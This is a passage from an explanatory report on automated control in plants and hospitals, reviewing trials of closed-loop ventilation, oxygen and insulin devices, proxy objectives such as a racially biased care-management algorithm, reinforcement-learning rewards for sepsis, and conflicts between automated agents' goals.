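### When a lost skill does not matter

Many people reply that society has lost skills before and managed well without them. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, gave an example in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). He used to worry that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons could treat many of those complications with the newer techniques, without opening the abdomen.

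A dependable machine can also make up for an unpractised supervisor. Suppose a controller fails once a month, and a practised operator mishandles one failure in 20. The plant has a mishandled failure about every 20 months. If a better controller fails only once in five years, the plant will have a mishandled failure every ten years, even if an unpractised operator mishandles half of them.

Colonoscopy may be another such case. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the 97 that didn't. If AI raises the rate by about 4 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland, it would have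 to be off for 40 per cent of procedures before patients as a whole were worse off.

This calculation is crude because it combines a gain from one country with a loss from another, and the Polish doctors showed no gain over their original rate even with AI. Researchers also don't yet know whether finding these extra adenomas prevents cancers. The veterans' health service found the results convincing enough to buy the software for all its facilities. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, compared the software to a car's reversing camera. Drivers may come to depend on the camera and have more accidents without it, but it may also prevent accidents.

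The argument from dependability works best where people can stop the process, as at Yokkaichi, or can tolerate a worse result for a while. Hospitals need to train ward staff to keep a patient breathing when a ventilator fails, if necessary by squeezing a bag, however rarely that happens. Chehade's example fits this distinction, because surgeons could give up the old skill only after they had another way to handle the emergency. Until then, patients presumably relied on older surgeons who still had the old skill.

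Knowledge of how to set objectives is harder to do without, because a column run to a poor target still makes butadiene and no alarm sounds. But far fewer people need this knowledge, so a plant could keep a small group who regularly run the process by hand, much as Toyota did in its forging shop, and leave the others to supervise. Some of the Yokkaichi staff who are helping to refine the AI probably remember adjusting the valves by hand. Operators hired since January 2022 will have had little chance to learn the column that way.

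## Hospital trials of machines that hold a target set by clinicians

How closely people need to supervise a machine, or keep practising its job, depends partly on how well it works. The evidence on this from hospitals is better than the company figures from Yokkaichi, because doctors have tested closed-loop machines in randomised trials. Chance decides whether each patient gets the machine or ordinary care, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

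A machine of this kind could hold the clinician's target more closely than staff do, save staff work, or make patients healthier. It can provide one of these benefits without the others, though people often treat them as one. So far, there is much more evidence for closer control than for better health. Most of the machines in these trials follow control rules that engineers wrote, so they are more like the controller on the syrup tank than an AI agent.

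### A ventilator that adjusts itself

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. On a conventional ventilator, clinicians set the size and frequency of the breaths and the percentage of oxygen in the air. They also set the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure that stays in the lungs after each breath out and keeps them from collapsing. Breaths that are too large can injure the lungs, and the right settings change as the patient gets better or worse.

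INTELLiVENT-ASV, a ventilation mode from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, takes over these settings. According to the company's *What is INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2017), the clinician first enters the patient's sex and height, from which the ventilator calculates an ideal body weight. The clinician then chooses target ranges for the oxygen in the patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in the air they breathe out.

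The ventilator suggests target ranges for several conditions. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the largest trial of the system, lists the ranges used in that trial. For normal lungs, they were 92 to 96 per cent for blood oxygen and 35 to 45 millimetres of mercury for carbon dioxide. For a brain injury, the oxygen range was 95 to 99 per cent and the carbon dioxide target was about 35 millimetres, because carbon dioxide widens the brain's blood vessels and can raise the pressure inside the skull. Clinicians could change these ranges at any time, and they also set limits on oxygen, PEEP and maximum airway pressure.

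A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and a second sensor measures carbon dioxide at the end of each breath out. According to Hamilton Medical's manual, each target has a separate controller. If blood oxygen falls below its range, the oxygenation controller raises the oxygen supplied, the PEEP or both, within the clinician's limits. If carbon dioxide rises above its range, the ventilation controller increases the volume of air the patient receives each minute, which clears more of the gas.

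If the ventilator raises that volume from 6 litres to 7, it could deliver the extra litre as larger breaths or as more of them, for example 14 half-litre breaths instead of 12. It picks the combination of breath size and rate that should take the least work and force, and recalculates breath by breath. When the patient starts to breathe unaided, an optional function gradually reduces the support and tests whether the patient can manage without it.

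The physician decides which settings the machine controls and remains responsible for the ranges and alarm limits. Some decisions stay manual, such as adjusting PEEP in patients with a brain injury.

### Better ventilation, but no sooner off the ventilator

In the ACTiVE trial, Jante Sinnige and colleagues tested the system in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland (*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*, 2026). They assigned 1,514 adults to automated or conventional ventilation within an hour of the patients going on a ventilator, so they had to ask for consent afterwards. They didn't get it for about a fifth of each group, which left 1,201 patients to analyse.

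The main outcome was the number of days, out of the first 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. A patient who died within the 28 days scored zero. Otherwise, a treatment could look good because patients died early and so spent little time on the ventilator.

The median was 16.7 days with the automated system and 16.3 with conventional ventilation. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if the groups had done equally well, was 0.91 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). About 37 per cent of patients in each group had died by day 28. Survivors on the automated system spent slightly longer on the ventilator (3.3 days against 2.6), though chance could explain the difference.

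The machine seemed to ventilate patients better. The researchers sorted breathing measurements into better and worse zones, and the odds of being in a better one were 1.5 times as high with automation. But only 13 per cent of patients had enough data for this comparison, as The Bottom Line points out, and the zones depend on a judgement of what good ventilation is. Fewer patients on the automated system needed rescue treatments, such as being turned face down to raise their oxygen levels (14.4 against 20.3 per cent), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

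The comparison group's care was unusually good, which may be why better ventilation didn't get patients off the machine sooner. Staff followed rules that limited the size and pressure of breaths, and checked at least three times a day whether each patient could do more of the breathing. In an analysis of 62 earlier trials, summarised by the medical research digest NEJM Clinician, automated weaning shortened ventilation in adults by an average of 1.7 days. But most of those trials were small or took place in units with variable practices, according to the digest's later comment on ACTiVE. A machine may mainly help units that don't already follow a good routine, which ACTiVE couldn't test because all its units followed one.

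Many of the patients also had problems that no ventilator setting could fix. In ATS Conference News' *Second Clinical Year in Review Session Tackles High-Yield Research* (2026), Nida Qadir, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, noted that only 32 per cent had needed a ventilator because of respiratory failure. About half had a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem, and how soon such patients come off the ventilator often depends on how well the brain recovers. In both groups, clinicians decided when to remove the breathing tube, so even if a machine had detected readiness early, the tube would have stayed in until a clinician decided to remove it.

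The trial protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022), lists an affiliation with Hamilton's research department. If that link had any influence, it probably favoured the machine, which makes the disappointing main result easier to believe.

### Oxygen for patients who breathe on their own

Many hospital patients need only extra oxygen through a mask or nasal tube. Nurses and respiratory therapists adjust the flow by hand, typically checking every one or two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on an ordinary ward. In the SAVE-O2 AI trial, a Danish device, the O2matic PRO100, adjusted the flow continuously. It reads blood oxygen from its own pulse oximeter and sets the flow between zero and 15 litres a minute.

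David Douin and colleagues published the trial in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. They assigned 300 adults at four American hospitals to the device or to manual adjustment for up to 72 hours. Both groups had the same target, a blood-oxygen level of 90 to 96 per cent, and the researchers reminded staff of it at least once a day. The results below come from Douin's *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* and from *Autonomous Oxygen Titration for Maintaining Normoxemia in Acutely Ill Adults*, Critical Care Reviews' appraisal of the published paper.

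| | Device (152 patients) | Staff (148 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the target range | 85% | 63% |
| Time above 96% | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| Time below 88% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Median time until the patient needed no extra oxygen | 1.05 days | 1.15 days |
| Patients who needed stronger breathing support | 14 | 11 |
| Deaths in hospital by day 28 | 4 | 5 |

The device held the target better. After adjustment, time within the range was 21 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 18 to 25. *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients* (Mól, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 earlier studies and estimated a similar gain of about 25 points. The likely reason is the same as for the two valves at Yokkaichi.

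Most of the gain came from avoiding too much oxygen. At these percentages, a patient would spend about seven hours a day above the range under manual control and a little over two with the device. Time below 88 per cent, which is usually the more urgent danger, would fall from about 52 minutes to 29.

It isn't clear how much patients gain from avoiding a few hours of slightly high oxygen readings. Critical Care Reviews cites three large trials in ventilated patients (UK-ROX, HOT-ICU and ICU-ROX) in which giving less oxygen did not reduce deaths. Those patients were much sicker, so the result may not apply here, but it gives little reason to expect a large benefit.

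SAVE-O2 AI was also far too small to show whether the machine affects death rates. If the true rates were 3.4 and 2.6 per cent, as in the table, researchers would need about 7,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. The patients were also fairly stable. Of the 2,663 people they screened, the researchers excluded 1,455 who were about to stop needing oxygen and 252 who were about to need stronger support.

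### Two sensors and two answers

Every patient in SAVE-O2 AI wore two pulse oximeters, one belonging to the device and one to the hospital, usually on different hands. Automatic control increased time in the range by 28 points according to the device's sensor, but by only 14 according to the hospital's. The main result of 21 points combines the two.

Two pulse oximeters on the same person often disagree by a few points, and the device responds only to the reading from its own. It is set to aim for 93 per cent. If its sensor reads 4 points lower than the hospital's, the device holds its own reading at 93, which counts as a success, while the hospital's sensor shows 97, which is outside the target range. Because the device corrects every drift it can measure, the remaining errors are mostly ones its sensor can't detect.

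The same effect probably worked in reverse for the other group. Staff presumably adjusted the oxygen by the hospital's monitor, so their results would look better on that sensor and worse on the device's. If so, the 28-point figure overstates the device's advantage and the 14-point figure may understate it. The published results don't include each group's average on each sensor, so they don't show how much each effect contributed. Measuring oxygen in arterial blood would be a better standard than either sensor, but the trial didn't do this. A hospital deciding whether to buy the device would be wise to rely on the 14-point figure.

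This matters most for patients whose oximeter consistently reads too high or too low. Pulse oximeters can read too high in people with dark skin, and the device would then give too little oxygen while its display stayed on target. The trial enrolled an unusually wide range of skin tones, and the device kept patients in range better in every group. But the researchers measured this using the oximeter readings, so the result doesn't show that the patients' true oxygen levels were right.

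In a more obvious signal failure, the device received a poor reading while a patient slept and raised the oxygen to its maximum of 15 litres a minute. The patient then had a nosebleed. The researchers afterwards required humidified oxygen at flows above 8 litres a minute, which protects the nose but doesn't stop the device from acting on a bad reading. The harm was minor, and the researchers recorded no serious adverse events. They had kept the hospital's oximeter connected to the central monitors because the device's alarm sounded only in the patient's room.

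### Insulin and the link from target to health

The case that keeping close to a target improves health is stronger for insulin than for oxygen. A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's blood sugar every few minutes, and a program uses the readings to set the flow from an insulin pump. This is harder than controlling oxygen because insulin keeps working for hours and the pump can't remove it. The program must therefore forecast the patient's blood sugar and cut the dose before the level falls too low.

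In a trial published in 2018, Lia Bally and colleagues tested such a system on general wards in England and Switzerland, assigning 136 patients with type 2 diabetes to automatic control or ordinary injections. Patients on the automatic system had their blood sugar in the target range 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those given injections, and spent no more time with dangerously low levels. Like SAVE-O2 AI, the trial showed that a machine held a target better, but it was too small to show whether patients recovered faster.

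A trial published in 2025 by Yogish Kudva and colleagues used a measure more closely tied to health. It followed 319 people with type 2 diabetes at home for 13 weeks and tracked HbA1c, a blood marker that reflects average blood sugar over two or three months. HbA1c fell from 8.2 to 7.3 per cent with automatic insulin and from 8.1 to 7.7 per cent without it. Thirteen weeks is too short to see fewer cases of blindness or kidney failure, but long trials in the 1990s had already shown, for both main types of diabetes, that lowering average blood sugar reduces damage to the eyes and kidneys. People who keep the lower level for years can therefore reasonably expect some benefit.

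No comparable evidence links the extra hours in range in SAVE-O2 AI to better health. The connection is more direct for very premature babies, because too much oxygen can damage their eyes and too little can kill them. *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial* (König, Stauch and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of automatic oxygen control in these babies. Its main outcomes are deaths and severe disease of the eyes, lungs or bowel, and then deaths and disability at two years of age. Unlike time in range, these outcomes can show whether automatic control helps patients.

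### Fewer adjustments and more alarms

A machine that performs only as well as the staff could still be worth having if it frees them for other work. The evidence that these machines do so is weaker than it first looks, mostly because researchers have measured workload by counting how often someone adjusts a setting.

*Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* (Botta, van Meenen and colleagues, 2024) compared INTELLiVENT-ASV with conventional ventilation in 53 patients, each of whom had three hours of both. The automated system held the target no better, with an average of 45.9 per cent of breaths in the best zone for oxygen under either method. Staff made fewer manual changes with the automated system, but it set off more oxygen-related alarms, which lasted longer and may have used up some of the time saved.

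The patients were stable and the test was short, so the machine had little chance to do better. These patients came from a larger trial that compared how much energy the ventilator put into the lungs. According to *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients*, the automated mode put in less energy in patients who made no effort to breathe, but not in the group as a whole.

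Bernardi, Bettex and colleagues (2024), in *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, list work that a count of adjustments leaves out, including setting up the machine, taking blood samples, watching the patient and answering alarms. They planned to record every alarm and manual change for 328 patients after heart surgery. This clearly improves on counting adjustments alone, but it would still miss the time spent watching patients unless somebody timed the staff. In their review of oxygen systems, Mól and colleagues also found that workload fell, but rated the evidence as low certainty.

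The claims about SAVE-O2 AI are even harder to assess. *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* (Kelley, 2026), a university announcement, says in its subheading that the device "reduces clinician workload". It reports fewer manual adjustments, but says that future studies will look at changes in workload. Critical Care Reviews found that the trial paper and one of its supplementary tables assign the counts of daily oxygen adjustments to opposite groups, so one of them must be wrong. The researchers didn't measure nursing time or the number of alarms.

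They also did not report how often clinicians overrode the device or temporarily took a patient off it, although they had planned to describe how well staff kept to the assigned method. An override count would show how often experienced staff thought the device was wrong. If staff intervened often, part of the 85 per cent would be due to them and not the device.

In ACTiVE, the median patient in the automated group spent 96 per cent of their ventilated hours in the automated mode, according to The Bottom Line. But clinicians could change the target ranges without leaving that mode, and the figure wouldn't show those changes. As at Yokkaichi, nobody has published what staff did while the automation was running.

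### When the loop fails

The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers how closed-loop medical devices should handle lost signals and faults. In 2023 the FDA finalized its guidance on these devices, in which it recommends that manufacturers plan what will trigger a fallback mode and how the device will alert staff. The guidance isn't legally binding.

The safest fallback for a device that loses its sensor reading depends on the treatment. A few minutes with too little oxygen can do more harm than an hour with too much, which is some reason to design oxygen devices to give more, though this would be wrong for some patients with severe chronic lung disease. Too much insulin becomes dangerous faster than too little, so pumps that lose contact with the glucose sensor typically stop making automatic changes after a short time and return to a slow rate that the patient's clinic has chosen in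 advance.

Another standard, IEC 60601-1-8, sorts medical alarms by how quickly someone must respond. High-priority alarms need an immediate response, medium-priority alarms need a prompt one, and low-priority alarms mainly keep staff informed. Hamilton Medical's *INTELLiVENT ASV alarm troubleshooting* gives medium priority to the alarm that sounds when the ventilator has raised oxygen to 100 per cent because of a low reading. It gives low priority to the alarm that sounds when the ventilation controller has reached its limit. This second alarm can mean that the machine can't reach the clinician's carbon dioxide target within the limits the clinician set. It may not be urgent, but only a person can decide whether to change the target or the limit.

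Neither alarm will detect a pulse oximeter that gives a steady, believable but wrong reading, so hospitals test the patient's blood. In the trial that Bernardi and colleagues planned, staff must switch off automatic control of oxygen and PEEP if the blood test shows an oxygen level more than 5 per cent below the oximeter's. In its manual, Hamilton Medical likewise requires monitoring independent of the ventilator and tells staff to compare its readings with blood tests. Until someone takes a blood sample, the ventilator may keep the patient at the wrong oxygen level while every reading stays within the range the clinician chose.

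## Whether an objective can capture what people want

A ventilator with perfect sensors will still keep a patient at the wrong oxygen level if the clinician chose the wrong range. When people do the work themselves, a poor instruction often does little harm because they fill in what it leaves out. A plant manager who tells an experienced operator to save steam doesn't have to add that customers must still accept the product. A controller that minimises a formula works only from that formula, so whoever automates the work has to put into the objective much of what the operator would have supplied. A language model may infer some of what is missing, but somebody then has to check what it inferred.

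People get objectives wrong in several ways. They may substitute something measurable for what they care about, called a proxy measure, and find that it tracks the real goal poorly. They may forget to include a limit, or misjudge how much of one good thing to give up for another. And if several machines share a plant, their objectives can conflict even if each is sensible on its own.

### How one weight changes what a machine does

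Engineers often write an objective as "minimise cost subject to limits". For a distillation column, the cost might be:

cost = A × (steam used) + B × (off-specification product)

Off-specification product isn't pure enough to sell as planned. The weights A and B set how much extra steam the plant will use to avoid a tonne of it. The reward for the AI at Yokkaichi has to strike a similar balance.

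In this example, a column has four possible settings and steam costs €30 a tonne, so A is 30. The last three columns of the table give the daily cost for three values of B.

| Steam per day | Off-specification product per day | B = €100 | B = €200 | B = €400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tonnes | 8 tonnes | €2,000 | €2,800 | €4,400 |
| 50 tonnes | 4 tonnes | **€1,900** | €2,300 | €3,100 |
| 60 tonnes | 2 tonnes | €2,000 | **€2,200** | €2,600 |
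| 70 tonnes | 1 tonne | €2,200 | €2,300 | **€2,500** |

The machine picks the cheapest setting, so it uses 50 tonnes of steam when B is €100 and 70 tonnes when B is €400. An accountant might choose €100 because purifying a bad tonne again costs that much. A sales manager who fears losing a customer might argue for €400. Both are pricing the same tonne, and the column's sensor readings can't be used to determine which price is right.

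A limit works differently from a weight. If the plant allows at most 3 tonnes of bad product a day, the machine must use at least 60 tonnes of steam even when B is €100. If the boiler can supply only 55 tonnes, no setting satisfies both limits, and a person has to decide which to relax.

The formula also leaves out the effect of warm cooling water on the river. Most of the heat that enters a column as steam leaves in its cooling water, so the 70-tonne setting sends warmer water back to the river. An operator might have considered the harm to fish, but unless somebody adds a limit on the water's temperature, the machine will warm the river whenever that saves a few euros elsewhere.

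### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known case of a bad proxy measure in medicine comes from American care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one widely used product favoured White patients over equally ill Black patients.

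Medical records contain no measurement of "need", so the manufacturer trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. This was a reasonable choice because sick people usually cost more, insurers already hold the figures, and the programmes partly aim to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared ten leading products by how well they predicted cost.

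Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software predicted costs almost equally well for the two groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, but poorer patients can still find it hard to get transport or time off work. Distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices may also reduce the care that Black patients receive.

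A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Leaving race out of the software's inputs did not prevent this, because the bias was in the quantity it predicted. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

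Human review corrected little of this. The hospital asked family doctors to consider every patient with a score above the 55th percentile for the programme, and 19.2 per cent of those who entered it were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, while picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then trained three new versions on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the software predicted total cost, 21 per cent when it predicted the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic illnesses. All three performed reasonably well by the usual measures, so a buyer comparing their accuracy would have seen little sign that they selected such different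 patients.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores, by a total of 48,772. The manufacturer and the researchers then had the software predict a mixture of health and cost, without changing anything else. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

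Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the researchers judged the new version by health, which was part of what it predicted. A count of chronic illnesses is also only a proxy for health, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. But blood tests and blood-pressure readings supported the main finding. The programmes also assume that extra nursing helps the sickest patients most, which the study did not test.

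### A reward for surviving sepsis

The care-management software chose patients for extra help. Reinforcement learning could go further and choose the treatment, in which case a bad reward would affect every dose. The most debated example is the treatment of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about how much of each to give.

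Doctors have traditionally aimed for an average blood pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, it is becoming clear that no single target suits every patient with sepsis. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried rewarding survival instead. Their system, the AI Clinician, had three parts:

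- **States.** The researchers summarised 48 facts about each patient every four hours, such as age, heart rate and blood tests, and sorted the results into 750 groups of similar conditions.
- **Actions.** The system chose one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations.
- **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned 100 points, and one who died lost 100. Nothing in between counted.

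The researchers developed the system on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 from 128 other hospitals. On the same scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of its treatment choices at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' choices. The system would have given vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, whereas doctors gave them 17 per cent of the time. The death rate was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses similar to the system's.

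No patient received treatment on the system's advice, so these figures depend on a statistical method called importance sampling. Using old records, the method gives more weight to the outcomes of patients whose doctors did what the system would have done. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is risky in sepsis. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper.

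In the simplest version of the method, a patient counts only if the doctors' treatment matched the system's choice at every step. Suppose doctors match that choice half the time and a patient's record contains 13 decisions, the average in the data Gottesman and colleagues used. Then one patient in 8,192 would match throughout, or two or three in a database of 20,000. More refined versions use more of the data but can introduce bias.

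Learned treatment rules can also make strange recommendations. Those developed by Gottesman and colleagues tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried, looked better. The rules were also unstable. When the researchers sorted the same patients into 100 groups from a different random starting point, the new rule agreed with the old one on only about 26 per cent of treatment choices.

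In February 2019, Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician, pointing out that a rule of never giving either drug scored better than the real doctors in most of the evaluations. The developers replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They explained that the method could judge the no-drug rule only on patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave.

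In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues explain the odd result but also concede that the method can rate a plainly dangerous rule above ordinary care. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a rule is good. The developers had tried to prevent strange advice by letting the system recommend only treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Even so, in 237 of the 750 groups, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment at most 5 per cent of the time, so the advice for those groups was based on few patients. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

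They made a better case for rewarding survival. Earlier trials had found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and some treatments that improved a short-term measurement had made long-term survival worse. They also noted that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". But a reward for survival arrives only at the end, so if a patient dies after 13 decisions, it is hard to tell which of them was wrong.

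### What later sepsis systems changed

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) narrows the problem. Its system, OVISS, decides each hour whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in a patient who is already receiving the usual one. Its reward also gives more frequent feedback, because it combines death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, blood lactate and the dose of the first drug. That makes learning easier, but it brings back blood pressure, the kind of short-term measure that the AI Clinician's developers had tried to avoid.

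The researchers tested the rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals that had played no part in training it. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of these patients, compared with the 31 per cent who received it. Where doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower. This result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave the five parts of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour steps. A hidden difference between patients could also explain the lower odds. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

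In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to learn a reward from doctors' writing rather than choose weights for it. A language model read the summary written at the end of each patient's hospital stay and scored the course of the illness from 1 (a rapid, possibly avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). On a sample of 150 summaries, its scores agreed with those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

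The researchers then paired patients with different scores and trained a reward to rank each pair correctly, using this formula:

probability that A's course was better than B's = e^(A's reward) ÷ (e^(A's reward) + e^(B's reward))

For example, if A's rewards add up to 2 and B's to 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that A did better. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the scores.

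The learned reward was more closely correlated with recovery than a reward based only on survival. Its correlation with days free of organ support, such as a ventilator, was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the survival reward. Its correlation with deaths was slightly weaker, at 0.57 against 0.64. The method still depends on a human judgement of what counts as a good outcome, in this case from the doctors who wrote the summaries. They knew how each case had ended, and some were describing their own work. If they wrote less carefully about some groups of patients, the reward could also reflect that difference, much as the care-management software reflected unequal spending.

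A good average score can also hide poor advice in the cases where doctors most want help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that compares a patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death. On 6,928 past patients, its choices scored better overall than the doctors' did. That advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The system appeared to do worse than the doctors for these patients, though chance could explain the difference.

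The same team gave 228 intensive-care doctors difficult written cases and had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment. Doctors working alone chose one of the best treatments 47 per cent of the time. Those who saw the system's recommendation did so 56 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so only 32 per cent of the time. A hospital that let this system act alone because its average score was good could therefore have made care worse for its most complicated patients. None of these sepsis studies has tested the advice on patients in a trial.

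### When two machines have different goals

An objective can also fail because it conflicts with another, even when each machine follows its own objective correctly. Suppose a production scheduler books a furnace from two to four o'clock because a customer's lorry leaves at five. At three, an energy agent cuts the furnace's power to keep the site below its electricity limit. The batch comes out underheated, and the scheduler books it again. The plant uses more electricity than if the first batch had finished, and the lorry leaves without its load.

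*Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) calls this "silent conflict", in which neither agent detects the other's goal until the plant misses a target or breaks a limit. It also describes "lost intent", in which the reason for a goal is lost when somebody turns the goal into set points. The furnace controller has a temperature and a time but no record of the lorry. If the lorry is three hours late, the batch could wait until electricity is plentiful, but neither agent has the information to work that out. If the customer cancels the order, the furnace still heats the batch.

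Engineers now settle conflicts between goals when they design a plant, and operators notice when something no longer makes sense. Markaj and colleagues expect this informal safeguard to disappear as plants automate more of the work. They propose software that records every active goal, along with the general way of reaching it, its requirements and the situation in which it applies. A language model converts an ordinary sentence into this format. Conventional code then checks whether the new goal needs the same resource as another goal at the same time, on incompatible terms. If so, the software explains the conflict and suggests a solution, which a person or the agent concerned can reject.

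The researchers have tested one scenario on a simple simulated plant. A scheduler wanted to run a batch from two to four o'clock, which would take the plant to about 92 per cent of its peak electrical load. An energy manager wanted to keep the load below 80 per cent from one to five. The software found the clash before the batch started and proposed waiting until five or reducing the batch's demand. Without the software, the simulated plant exceeded the limit.

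This conflict was easy to find because both goals set a number for the same quantity. A scheduler that runs a pump faster also conflicts with a maintenance agent meant to make the pump last until spring, but to detect that conflict, the software would need information about how speed wears out a pump. The researchers saved the language model's output so that others could repeat the result, but they did not measure how often the model misreads a goal. They suggest asking operators to confirm its interpretation, which seems essential. They have not yet connected the software to real industrial controllers.

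### Finding a bad objective early

Hard limits are the most dependable remedy when people already know what must not happen. They are a poor way to describe everything else people want, because each new limit leaves the machine with fewer options, and eventually with none. Restricting a machine too much can also create new errors. When Gottesman and colleagues let a system decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

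Using several measures limits the damage one bad proxy can do, and combining health with cost greatly improved the care-management software. But adding measures together requires weights, and the OVISS result depended on them. It is often better to keep one good measure out of the objective and use it as a check. In SAVE-O2 AI, the hospital's own oxygen sensor served as this check, and the device's advantage was half as large when measured by that sensor as when measured by the device's own sensor.

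Trial runs are a good way to expose a wrong trade-off. The owner of the invented column could change B in a simulator and see the effect on steam before buying any. The maker of the care-management software could have tested it without a simulator, by running it on the previous year's patients and checking how ill the selected people were. That test works only if somebody thinks to compare the right groups.

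A simulator also has to model the process accurately. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of systems that simulate how patients respond to treatment, warns that an inaccurate simulator can amplify bias. A hospital also can't rely on tests done elsewhere. *medR* (2026), which presents a method for designing medical rewards automatically, reports that an existing reward for ventilator treatment gave too little feedback for training on the study's own group of patients, so the study had to use another.

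The people affected by an automated decision may notice what the designers missed. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) proposed that a rotating panel of these people and experts from several fields should investigate the effects of such decisions. A patient who had struggled to get appointments could probably have told the manufacturer that low spending doesn't mean good health. In a factory, maintenance staff and neighbours might report the worn valve or the warm river. Kusner and Loftus noted that most work of this kind had concerned criminal justice, and they offered no trial showing that panels catch bad objectives. A panel would at least need to see whom the software selects and what happens to them, because few people could spot the problem in a formula.

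### Who sets the weights

The accountant and the sales manager disagree about the price of a bad tonne, and the engineer who types in the number may settle the disagreement without knowing about it. Engineers are the right people to say how far the level in a column can safely drift, but they have no special knowledge of what a lost customer costs or how warm the neighbours will let the river get. A plant manager who answers for both profit and quality can reasonably set the prices, but shouldn't be free to loosen safety or environmental limits to improve the score. Regulators usually fix some of those limits.

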